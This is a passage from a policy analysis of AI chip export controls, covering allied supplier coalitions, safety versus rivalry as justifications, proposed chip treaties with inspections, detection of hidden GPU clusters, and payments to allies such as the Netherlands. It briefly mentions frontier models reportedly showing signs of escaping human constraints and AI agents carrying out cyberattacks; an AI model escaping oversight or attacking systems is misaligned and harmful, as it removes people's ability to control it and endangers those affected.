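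American officials have maintained that position with their chip partners. The National reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official for economic affairs, said at a Pax Silica event in June 2026 that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". ITIF reports that by August, 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, ten more than had signed the supply-chain declaration.

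This year's European remarks have also focused on concerns other than AI safety. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) cites prosperity and economic security. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has said that his country shares American concerns about sensitive technologies, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*. But his government opposes the MATCH Act because of sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Even critics who want stricter Dutch controls often cite ordinary national security. AI Policy Bulletin's *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026) says that ASML's sales and servicing in China undermine Dutch security interests by helping China make AI chips.

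Public concern about AI varies widely by country. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025 and found that a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, while 16% were more excited than concerned. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. In a 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG the same year, about 70% said that AI needs regulation. Neither survey measured whether people would give up export income to make AI safer, and some of the concern may be about jobs or fake videos. The polls suggest that voters might accept safety as a reason for the controls, but not that they are calling for controls on those grounds.

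### What safety would ask of the United States

If the danger is that someone builds an AI system they can't control, an American company could do that too. A government that asks ASML to give up sales for safety's sake would have to explain why it lets American developers race ahead. O'Keefe accepts this, so his package includes domestic regulation. But he doubts it would be easy to get governments to regulate their own AI projects, or to be strict with the national companies they rely on for security.

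Anthropic links competition with China to safety by arguing that a large American lead would leave more room for caution. It also presents evidence that Chinese labs are less careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed testing whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Chinese labs are less careful, keeping chips from them serves safety as well as competition.

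An ally would still have to trust American companies to use their lead for safety work and not just to pull further ahead, and Washington hasn't promised that they will. Anthropic's own account of Chinese labs also weakens one part of the misuse argument. Anthropic says the labs seem to be moving away from publishing their models' weights, which would leave terrorists fewer powerful models to download, although the older ones will remain available.

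The H200 sales are harder to reconcile with a safety rationale. An ally can understand why a country would sell its rival second-best chips to keep customers and get rare earths. But if Washington said the chips might help cause a catastrophe, a share of the revenue would be a strange condition for allowing the sales. The published conditions also don't require Chinese buyers to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

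Chung makes a similar point about security in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, arguing that allies have less incentive to cooperate when the United States treats its controls as something to trade with Beijing. He wants Washington to concentrate on the threat it shares with its allies. Trading the controls away would probably do more damage if they had been justified by safety, because allies already expect great powers to bargain over economic advantage.

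### Who benefits and who loses sales

Everyone would benefit from a lower risk of AI catastrophe, including countries that kept selling chips, but the lost sales would fall on a few firms. The MATCH Act, for example, puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. If that is a yearly figure and a third of it would be profit, the Netherlands would lose about $3 billion a year, from an economy that produces about $1.3 trillion a year. If we also assume that an AI catastrophe would cost the country one year's output, then by this rough calculation, giving up the sales would be worthwhile for the Netherlands' own sake only if it reduced the yearly risk by at least 0.23 percentage points.

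The world economy is about 90 times larger than the Dutch economy, so for the world as a whole, reducing the risk by about 0.0026 percentage points would be enough. If the reduction falls between that figure and the Dutch threshold, the restriction is worth having, but the Dutch would lose by paying for it themselves, so others would need to compensate them. If the Dutch thought a catastrophe might kill everyone and valued avoiding it at fifty years of output, their own threshold would drop to about 0.005 points. They might then accept the loss without any payment if they believed the restriction would reduce the risk by that much, though nobody can currently show that it would.

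The Dutch are less tempted to free-ride than countries that make etching tools or memory, because they supply most immersion DUV machines. A safety rationale would therefore probably work best for the controls that already depend least on a coalition.

### What safety would mean for China

If the aim is to keep chips from developers who take dangerous risks, China would have a good claim to buy them if it met the same standards as everyone else. Japan's controls already apply to every destination, so in principle Tokyo could start judging licence applications by the buyer's safety practices. Belfield sees a route to looser restrictions as an advantage over the current controls. O'Keefe leaves open whether China should be a member, but he thinks its absence would seriously weaken his scheme if it developed its own chip industry.

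Admitting China to the arrangement could be a success for a government that mainly fears AI, but it would defeat the purpose for one that mainly wants to weaken China. The safety rationale could therefore keep the suppliers cooperating while ending China's exclusion. Some strategies that rely on chip controls, such as a long halt under treaty, could use that result. But an American lead of 12 to 24 months would be much harder to keep if China could buy as many chips as it wanted.

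### What a serious AI incident could change

A disaster might persuade governments faster than any argument, but alarming events don't always lead to export controls. The main nuclear suppliers began to organise within about a year of India's 1974 nuclear test. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments agreed within five months on two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed. Other governments cooperated with the Soviet Union, even during the Cold War, because they needed its information about the accident.

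European voters' reaction to an AI incident would depend largely on whose AI was responsible. If terrorists used a Chinese model to make a weapon, voters might well support stricter limits on chips for China. If an American company lost control of its own system, voters would be more likely to demand limits on American companies, and perhaps an agreement that included Beijing. The cyberattacks by AI agents that Amodei described in September had no obvious effect on the Dutch debate, and two months later the government was still arguing about sovereignty and ASML.

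Attention to a single AI accident might also fade within a year or two, whereas Russia's war kept renewing the case for sanctions on Russia. Governments would have to write lasting controls into law before that happened. A severe incident could also come too late, because withholding new chipmaking machines would do little about the chips already running the dangerous system.

### Adding safety to rivalry, or replacing it

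The repeated game in the section on cartels shows how a second reason to keep the controls could help. One ally got 1 a year from keeping the agreement and 2 a year if it collapsed. With a discount factor of 0.9, it needed a payment of about 1.7 a year to stay. A safety benefit of the same size would have the same effect, if the ally lost it when the agreement collapsed. With a benefit of 2, the ally would get 3 a year from staying and 9 from a year of secret selling. The lowest discount factor at which it would keep the agreement would then be (9 − 3)/(9 − 2), or about 0.86. Since the ally's discount factor is 0.9, it would stay without any payment.

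A government with two reasons to keep the controls should also keep them longer than a government with one. Suppose that each reason independently has a 5% chance every year of permanently losing its force, and that either is enough to keep a government in the coalition. A single reason has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, and there is an 84% chance that at least one of the two will. But the reasons might not be independent. Better relations with China would make a safety agreement with it more likely, so the allies could lose both reasons for excluding it at about the same time.

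The result reverses if the controls need both reasons to hold. If Washington refuses to sell etching tools because of rivalry and Japan refuses because of safety, China could buy the tools as soon as either reason failed, and the chance of the controls lasting ten years would be only 36%. A coalition with mixed motives is therefore stronger if each government holds both reasons than if different governments hold different ones.

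Beijing would have an incentive to divide such a coalition. Miers and Morgan's model predicts that a target can split countries that impose sanctions with several goals, unless an organisation holds them together. China can't do much about rivalry, but it could offer inspections of its largest AI projects in return for chips. The Dutch might think this a good bargain while Washington refused it. Safety standards could also shorten the controls by giving them clear conditions for removal for the first time. Attia and Grauvogel find that sanctions tend to be shorter when such conditions are clear.

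Replacing rivalry with safety as the reason for the controls looks much riskier than adding safety as a second reason. Even if concern about AI were as durable as rivalry, the controls would have only a 60% chance of lasting ten years. If that concern faded at 10% a year, the chance would be 35%. The United States might also stop pressing its allies, since its own controls and nearly all the pressure it has applied have been about China. An ally that had been refusing sales to avoid American punishment could then sell freely, unless it had come to fear AI enough to keep refusing.

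## Regimes that exclude China and regimes that include it

An exclusionary regime denies China chips. It doesn't need China's consent, but it lasts only as long as every supplier keeps turning down sales. An inclusive regime would let China buy chips if it accepted the same limits and inspections as everyone else. Suppliers would give up far fewer sales, since they would refuse only the states that stayed out. But the regime would work only if China kept preferring membership and each side could catch the other cheating.

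### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would build on today's export controls but give countries a way to have them lifted. It borrows from Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which members may export nuclear material and processing equipment to non-nuclear states only if international inspectors can monitor their use. A new International AI Agency would check whether each country regulates frontier AI properly, and members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that passed. A country that failed could improve its rules and try again.

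The best chips go out of date within a few years, so Belfield considers them hard to stockpile. A country that bought plenty in 2026 would need new ones by about 2028 to keep up, so suppliers could keep using access as an incentive long after the first sale.

Belfield would build the agreement in four phases. Ansari's review of 20 hardware mechanisms gives an idea of how ready each one is:

| Phase | What members would do | Readiness |
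|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give every top chip a unique ID and record its transfers in a registry | Near-term |
| 2 | Hold the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip, and audit sellers at random | Inspectors could start now |
| 3 | Build controls into new chips, such as location checks, remote shut-off and approval of large training runs by several parties | Near-term for location checks, research stage for shut-off, speculative for joint approval |
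| 4 | Refuse chips to countries that don't take part in the agency | Export controls exist, but the agency doesn't |

Belfield sees advantages in having every major AI developer in the same agency. But hostility between Washington and Beijing, Chinese anger about the export controls and American fear of espionage make an agency of American allies more likely. The agreement would therefore exclude China at first but leave open the possibility of it joining later.

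### How Belfield's assumptions have held up

Belfield wrote in 2024 that the export controls had enough bipartisan support in the US to continue "for the foreseeable future". That has held for Congress, which is trying to tighten the controls, but not for the White House, which now lets Nvidia apply to sell H200s to China in return for a share of the revenue. Belfield wanted to offer such access in exchange for safety regulation instead.

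Belfield also relied on assessments that smuggling was "relatively small and insignificant". But according to the middle estimate given to the Senate this year, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power.

The paper put Chinese self-sufficiency "years if not decades away". It still looks years away, since Huawei will make just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but "decades" looks doubtful now that China has a prototype EUV machine. Belfield's point about stockpiling holds for finished chips but not for chipmaking machines, which Chinese firms bought in huge numbers before the rules took effect.

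The agency, which is the part of the plan that would let China in, has made the least progress. Belfield expected it to grow out of the international AI summits and the network of government AI safety institutes, but it has not. Washington has also revoked the reporting rules for large training runs that Belfield hoped to build on, so the United States itself might not pass the agency's test. The parts of the plan that help to exclude China have advanced. Chip tracking, for example, is closer to becoming law because the defence bill now before Congress includes the Chip Security Act.

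### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check that each country's regulators enforced agreed minimum standards. Those regulators would oversee the AI labs, so a government with secrets to protect wouldn't have to let international inspectors into its leading companies. This partly answers Belfield's worry about espionage.

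Uncertified countries could lose access to chips, and certified countries could also refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. The import ban would hurt China even if China made all its own chips. But companies now use AI in so much of their work that a strict ban could cover most of what China exports. European governments would have to give up a vast amount of cheap goods and accept Chinese retaliation, so Beijing might reasonably doubt that they would impose it.

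Trager and colleagues propose that a country keep its certificate only if its laws require it to enforce the trade bans. Members would normally be tempted to leave enforcement to the others, but under this rule a member that didn't enforce the bans would face them itself. The rule still depends on someone being willing to decertify a country as powerful as the United States or China.

Trager and colleagues limit the scheme to civilian AI because they expect military arms control to be slower and harder. For many risks this is a sensible start, but it would leave a large gap in any agreement between the United States and China, since either could train a forbidden model in a military laboratory. They also suggest that a small group of states could begin the scheme and admit others later, in which case it might start without China.

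### A treaty with China as a founder

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would make China and the United States the two founding members of its Executive Council. The council could adopt a new policy only if both agreed, and either could veto the decisions of the technical body that ran the monitoring. In an emergency, the head of that body could lower the limits on training unilaterally, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

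Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site and register it. Members would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. A developer in any member country would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors to do a medium-sized training run.

Scher and colleagues think the United States and China could together bring nearly every other country into an agreement by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, threatening sanctions. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound by the agreement without signing it. It already does this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors check its nuclear plants under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

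The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have no seat on the council at first, although the council could add states with particular leverage over AI. They would have a strong claim to seats because the treaty relies on them to refuse sales to outsiders. A Dutch government that "will not be dictated to" by Washington would be unlikely to prefer taking instructions from Washington and Beijing together.

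The draft's rules for surprise inspections look weak. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the council agreed unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a tougher rule, under which a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it, yet no member has ever requested one. Each side of the AI treaty could also use its own intelligence services, and a veto would itself be a warning sign.

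| Design | China's place | What outsiders lose | What would most likely undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's controls | The target | The best chips and chipmaking tools | A supplier sells, or China makes its own |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Outside at first, with a way in | Large purchases of the best chips | The same, or nobody certifies anyone |
| Certified countries | Free to qualify | Chips, and markets for goods made with AI | Importers won't enforce the ban |
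| US–Chinese treaty | Founder with a veto | AI chips and the means to make them | Either founder leaves or cheats unseen |

Another draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), draws on both the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Al Ramiah and colleagues draw on the same two treaties and say they aren't assuming the political will exists.

### What inspectors could find

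Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: preventing misuse of chips at monitored sites, making sure new chips go to those sites, and finding hidden chips. The third is much harder than the first two, which they expect to be manageable because inspectors could cut a site's power or halt chip production as a last resort.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s and their cooling fit in a 12-metre container. One program for spotting data centres from space found all those above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every smaller one.

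These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out. They cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to a company. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

Whether inspectors can find enough hidden chips to enforce a treaty depends on the treaty's compute limit. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which sixteen H100s would reach in about two years and 10,000 would reach in 28 hours. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷, which would take 10,000 H100s more than three years. Satellites could therefore detect many violations of the higher limit today, but they would be nearly useless for enforcing the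 lower one. Even at the higher limit, a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could break the treaty in about four months. The limit also has to come down as algorithms improve.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is what a regime that includes China needs most. Inspectors would have to visit Chinese chip factories as well as TSMC's. The factories are far too big to hide, but Beijing would have to let foreigners inspect an industry it has spent years trying to protect. The treaty would depend more on that access as China made more chips.

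Hardware could eventually do some of the inspectors' work. Ansari reports that software can check a chip's location by timing its replies to servers in known places, and that setting up and running such a system for several years might cost less than $1 million. The mechanisms a treaty needs most, including trustworthy counts by chips of their own operations and cryptographic proof of what a developer has trained, are much less mature. If chip firms started now, these could come into wide use between about 2032 and 2034. Ansari expects that sometime between 2032 and 2036, chipmaking will become too dispersed for governments to require such features.

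Ansari thinks the hardware needn't be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find. A government laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but is unlikely to manage thousands. A secret back door added during design or manufacturing would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

China has reason to worry that American chips could be controlled remotely. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20 chip, after American politicians had called for location tracking in exported chips. A remote off-switch would reassure the US government, but it would also make American chips less attractive to China, which the US government hoped to tempt with them.

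### What chip access is worth to China

China would have a reason to join an inclusive regime if

*a* + *s* > *c*

Here *a* is the yearly value to China of buying foreign chips, *s* is the value it puts on other countries' restraint, and *c* is what it would lose by accepting limits and inspections itself. Nobody has measured any of these.

The usual worry is that *a* will shrink as China makes more of its own chips. Suppose full access is worth 10 to a country that makes no chips, and that this value falls in proportion to the share of its chip needs the country can meet at home. If *s* is 2 and *c* is 6, China would join as long as it made less than 60% of the chips it needed. Above that share, an offer of chips alone would not be enough to persuade it to join.

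Access to Nvidia's chips may become more valuable to China over the next few years. If China could buy a tenth of Nvidia's output this year, it would get about 2.6 times as much computing power as Huawei will produce. Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall to about 1% of Nvidia's computing power by 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese memory. A tenth of Nvidia's output would then provide about ten times as much computing power as Huawei's. On these numbers, the inducement would still be growing in 2028 and would shrink only once Chinese factories started to catch up. But Chinese firms might not be able to afford that many chips, and Bernstein expects Chinese chipmakers to be able to meet all domestic demand by 2028.

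China also has to believe that the offer will last. With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent access that yields 10 a year is worth 100 in total. If China expects a 25% chance each year of losing access for good, the total falls to about 31. The short-lived H20 ban gave Beijing good reason to expect such reversals, and its reluctance to let Chinese companies buy the chip afterwards suggests that it already discounts American offers heavily. A treaty that a president couldn't easily undo would make the same chips worth more to China.

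Easing controls early has the opposite problem, because China has little reason to accept inspectors in return for chips it can already buy. The H200 licences have given away part of that inducement. Washington can still offer its newer chips, and the allies can offer their chipmaking tools. If they trade these for restraint, they would do better to sell chips in yearly instalments than tools, since a chipmaking machine keeps working for many years after a deal collapses.

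### What China says it wants

China has consistently objected to being excluded. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, the Chinese officials complained about American restrictions.

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Chinese officials have mostly described it as a way to share AI with developing countries and coordinate rules, a far more limited role than that of an agency that could send inspectors into data centres.

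Chinese warnings about the dangers have become much stronger, however. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative.

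If Chinese leaders believe this, *s* is rising, and they might accept limits even as chip access loses value. But an essay is not an offer to accept limits, and fear of AI is also a convenient argument for an international body based in Shanghai.

China's record in arms control is mixed. It belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention and has accepted hundreds of inspections under it. But it has refused to join American and Russian nuclear arms talks, arguing that the countries with by far the largest arsenals should cut first. It might well make a similar argument against a treaty that froze AI development while American companies were ahead.

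### Build a lead first, or negotiate first

Anthropic thinks talks with China will go best once the United States has a large lead, and the allies should tighten the controls until then. It calls a lead a prerequisite for getting good terms from authoritarian states, but supports talks with Chinese safety experts in the meantime.

This makes some sense, since China would want foreign chips most when it was furthest behind. But Anthropic is aiming for a large lead in 2028, when it expects transformative AI to exist, while Scher and colleagues want to halt AI development before anyone has trained a dangerous system. A lead in 2028 might help secure rules for using advanced AI, but it would come too late for the treaty they propose.

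A large lead could also make both sides less willing to stop, because the United States would give up more and China would accept a permanent second place. The United States and the Soviet Union began their first strategic arms talks in 1969, when the Soviet arsenal was approaching the American one in size. But in 1922, Japan agreed to limit its battleships to 60% of the American or British tonnage, though it had left the treaty by the end of 1936.

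Scher and colleagues would rather negotiate early, because delay makes it more likely that governments will build secret data centres, that AI will speed up its own development, and that more countries will be able to make the chips. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

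Chatham House doubts that chips will work as a bargaining tool for long, because smuggling and better algorithms keep weakening the controls. It recommends that the United States and its partners also limit large training runs and check who uses powerful models through the cloud. These controls would give the allies something to negotiate with if chips mattered less, though Chatham House intends the controls mainly to be used against adversaries.

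In early talks, Washington might relax its controls in return for promises it can't check. Belfield avoids choosing between the two sequences. Strengthening the controls keeps a wider agreement possible without governments having to commit themselves soon. But that option loses value each year that the chokepoint weakens, and it could be worth very little by the time governments use it.

The sequences conflict less than their defenders suggest, because governments can negotiate without selling China chips. They could spend the next two years setting up a chip registry, training inspectors and testing location checks while the controls stayed in force. Scher and colleagues' plan begins with transparency and confidence-building, and Amodei wants to coordinate with China without weakening export controls. If AI that can replace the best researchers arrives in 2027, as some forecasters expect,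 even this would be too slow, and an agreement would then have to rely on resident inspectors and spies.

The main disagreement is over the purpose of the lead in chips. The lead gives Washington something to trade only if it would eventually sell China chips in exchange for verified restraint. If Washington wants to keep China behind indefinitely, Beijing has no reason to let inspectors in.

### What the nuclear bargain can teach

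Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Most people consider the treaty a success despite these failures. Scher and colleagues can't accept similar failures in an AI agreement, because they believe a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

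China denounced the early nuclear agreements as a superpower monopoly, tested its first bomb in 1964 and joined the NPT only in 1992, as one of five recognised nuclear powers. In 1997, it promised Washington that it would start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. The following year, a long-delayed agreement that allowed American nuclear sales to China took effect. China has therefore limited its nuclear exports before in return for access to American ones, but it did not give up any of its own weapons.

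Several differences make the bargain harder to copy for chips. Suppliers could offer a country reactors and refuse it enrichment plants, whereas the same chip can run a hospital's software or help train a dangerous model. Ansari points out that border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation, which chips don't give off, and that anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them. The amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb stays roughly the same, while the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of about three each year.

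Chips have one clear advantage over nuclear goods as a target for controls. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group also shows a drawback that including a rival can have. It decides by consensus, and China, which joined in 2004, has for years blocked India from joining. In 2008, under American pressure, the group had already let its members sell to India, although India had never signed the NPT. India thus got much of the access that other countries had received in return for signing. If Washington won similar exceptions for its friends under a chip agreement, China would have less reason to comply.

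The group's origins are more encouraging. The Soviet Union helped found it in 1975, although CoCom had been denying the country technology for 25 years and continued to do so until the Cold War ended. The United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate because both already had nuclear weapons and neither wanted other countries to get them. Similarly, the United States and China could agree to keep large numbers of chips away from terrorists and unsupervised developers while the allies kept denying China their best chips.

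China's own interest in keeping dangerous AI out of other hands would be enough reason for it to join such an agreement, and its cooperation would become more useful as it began to export chips. The agreement wouldn't restrain American or Chinese developers, so it couldn't replace a halt. But it could survive a breakdown in relations over the export controls, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group survived the renewed US-Soviet hostility of the early 1980s.

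## Institutions and incentives that could make a supplier coalition last

To keep chip technology from China, an ally needs the legal power to stop a sale, enough staff to catch firms that break the rules, and the will to use both. Allen and Goldston (2025) call these authority, capacity and will in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*. The allies mostly have the authority already, capacity is fairly cheap to buy, and will is the hardest to secure.

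### What allied laws allow

Governments use four kinds of export control on chip technology. List-based controls cover particular goods, such as etching machines. End-user controls cover particular buyers, and end-use controls cover anything that a buyer wants for a particular purpose. Services controls cover work, such as repairing a machine or advising a factory. This is how the main suppliers compared in March 2025, according to Allen and Goldston:

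| | Goods on its own list | Named buyers | End uses | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, with rules for China alone | Yes, including Chinese chip firms | Weapons and advanced chipmaking | Weapons and advanced chipmaking |
| Netherlands and Germany | Yes, for all destinations | Only through sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses |
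| Japan | Yes, for all destinations | Mostly firms linked to weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction |
| South Korea | Possible since August 2024, but not used for advanced chips | Names on UN sanctions lists | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction |
| Taiwan | Yes, with 12 categories of tool restricted for China | Yes | Weapons of mass destruction | Only under other laws |

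All of these governments can put advanced chips and tools on a control list, but none of the allies had a real equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. Without such a rule, companies can avoid controls by moving production abroad. Japanese firms did this after Japan restricted exports of some chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, shifting production to their South Korean subsidiaries. A toolmaker could do the same to supply China, although production of lithography machines is much harder to move than production of chemicals.

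The services gap matters more, because ASML's engineers keep China's existing machines running. In 2022, the United States decided that helping an advanced Chinese chip factory could amount to supporting weapons of mass destruction. Allen and Goldston argue that European governments could adopt the same interpretation without passing new laws. A firm might challenge that interpretation in court, since most chips have nothing to do with such weapons. But allied officials admitted to Allen and Goldston that, after Russia invaded Ukraine, they used existing laws to impose restrictions they had thought would require new ones.

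Some of the gaps have narrowed since the study. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. Its trade agreement with the United States also requires Taiwan to adopt a version of the foreign direct product rule, Just Security reports. In November 2025, the EU put several chipmaking tools on its common control list. But member states still make and enforce their own controls, as CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* points out, so the Dutch government decides whether ASML gets a licence.

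### Enforcement staff and shared intelligence

More staff would help with smuggling and lax licensing. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had a budget of $222 million in 2024, almost twice what Germany planned to spend on its export control office in 2025, but it still struggles. Its licensing workload has roughly doubled since 2012, and its head said in 2024 that its data tools were inadequate. Its penalties can also be very small. The bureau fined the chipmaker GlobalFoundries about 3% of the value of the wafers the company had shipped to a blacklisted Chinese firm.

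The bureau also negotiates with allies, but it has become worse equipped to do so. CSIS reports that the bureau has cut back staff contacts with foreign governments and lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier deals. Rehiring people with that experience would take time but cost far less than paying allies for lost sales.

Sharing intelligence is cheaper still, and it directly addresses allies' willingness to maintain the controls. The first Trump administration reportedly persuaded Dutch leaders to block EUV exports in 2019 partly by showing them classified reports on what China might do with the machines. In a 2020 memo, the Dutch defence ministry concluded that further exports of advanced chip technology would make a NATO member more likely to face advanced weapons one day. But former American officials have said that allied governments don't really understand the reasons for the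 newer controls. Intelligence may persuade them again, though it will be less convincing while Washington licenses H200 sales to China.

### A new CoCom

The idea of reviving CoCom is older than the current controls. In January 2022, Japanese press reports described American and Japanese plans for a new framework to control advanced technology, according to Cho's *US and Japan to Create 'Modern-Day CoCom'... Strengthening Checks on China*. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2024) recommended CoCom-style consultation.

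Just Security proposes a voluntary "CoCom 2.0" made up of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. Its controls would begin with chipmaking tools and later cover the rest of the supply chain. A standing body could reassure each member that the others are refusing the same sales, and could update the rules when Chinese firms find a way around them. It would also be faster than Wassenaar, where adding an item can take up to three years.

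The STRIDE Act would start the process from the American side by directing the secretary of state to agree on shared objectives with allies and align controls on tools, materials, design software and skilled workers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 44 to 0 in April 2026, according to LegiList's *STRIDE Act*, but it isn't law. It would require the United States to coordinate with its allies, a much weaker commitment than agreeing to be bound by their decisions.

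Just Security doesn't propose a voting rule, although the rule would greatly affect how often new restrictions pass. If each of the six members has an independent 90% chance of supporting a restriction, it passes 53% of the time when all six must agree and 98% of the time when four are enough. But the Dutch government objects to Washington dictating its policy, so it is very unlikely to let four other governments do so.

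A more acceptable rule might let each member veto new restrictions on its own firms but require everyone's consent before any member loosens an existing one. This would make existing controls easier to keep, though new ones would still be hard to add. The rule would also have to bind the United States. Had it been in force, the Netherlands or Japan could have blocked the H200 sales, much as a single objection could block a sale in the original CoCom. This power over American decisions is probably what the allies would value most and what Washington would find hardest to accept.

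The evidence that such a body would prolong the controls is modest. CoCom lasted 44 years, but its members dropped many of its restrictions. Drezner's work suggests that institutions help coalitions, though it is only weak evidence that they make coalitions last longer. Such a body also can't give its members an interest in denying sales if they don't already have one. It would help most with governments that are willing to refuse sales as long as they can be sure everyone else is refusing too.

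### Coordination backed by threats

Just Security also wants Congress to pass the MATCH Act, so that Washington can threaten allies that refuse to cooperate. Coercion is faster than setting up a new organisation, which could spend years negotiating its rules. The version of the act that the Dutch are fighting gives allies 150 days, down from 240 in an earlier version. The Dutch have also mostly given way to American pressure in the past, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026).

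Threats can keep an ally in the coalition even if it would prefer to leave, but they give it less reason to report smuggling, suggest new controls or interpret the rules strictly. Washington can't easily force an ally to do any of these. If Congress passes the act, the Dutch trade minister intends to ask the administration not to enforce it. Washington would then have to choose between punishing an ally and showing the others that it won't carry out its threat.

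### How much restraint would cost

Park argues that Washington should offset the uneven costs that its controls impose on allies. Suppose that a restriction costs the Netherlands *π* in profit each year and leads to Chinese retaliation that costs it *r*. The Dutch value the denial at *b* a year, and if they sell, they expect American punishment that costs them *q*. They will prefer denial to selling if they receive a yearly payment of at least

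*T* = *π* + *r* − *b* − *q*

The earlier rough estimate of ASML's lost profit under the MATCH Act gives a *π* of $3 billion. Nobody has measured the other terms, so suppose that *r* is $0.5 billion, *b* is $1 billion and there is no American threat. The payment then has to be at least 3 + 0.5 − 1 = $2.5 billion a year. The table shows how it changes with one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Payment needed each year |
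|---|---|
| Basic case | $2.5 billion |
| ASML can replace half the lost profit by selling elsewhere | $1 billion |
| The United States threatens punishment worth $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| The same threat, but the Dutch resent it and no longer value the denial | $2.5 billion |
| Each year of refusal permanently costs ASML 2% of its Chinese business | $3 billion |

The last row uses a discount factor of 0.9, which makes ASML's future profits from China worth about $27 billion. Losing 2% of them costs about $0.5 billion.

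Threats could reduce the payment needed to hold the coalition together, but the resentment they cause can cancel out the whole saving. The payment would also be lower in a boom, when refusing Chinese orders costs ASML less.

The cartels that compensated their members and France's cancelled nuclear sale to South Korea are some evidence that payments work. But the cartel payments were between firms, and the nuclear payment was for a single sale. A yearly payment would give allies a reason to exaggerate their losses and threaten to sell. Japan and South Korea would ask for the same treatment, and American toolmakers would ask why their government was paying their foreign competitors. Funding $2.5 billion from Washington's 25% share of H200 revenue would require Nvidia to sell China $10 billion worth of those chips, which would make the Dutch restrictions less useful.

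The payment also has to reach the people who influence the decision. Money for the Dutch treasury wouldn't compensate ASML's shareholders, many of whom live abroad, and money for ASML wouldn't help a Dutch exporter that China had punished.

### Purchases, research and market access

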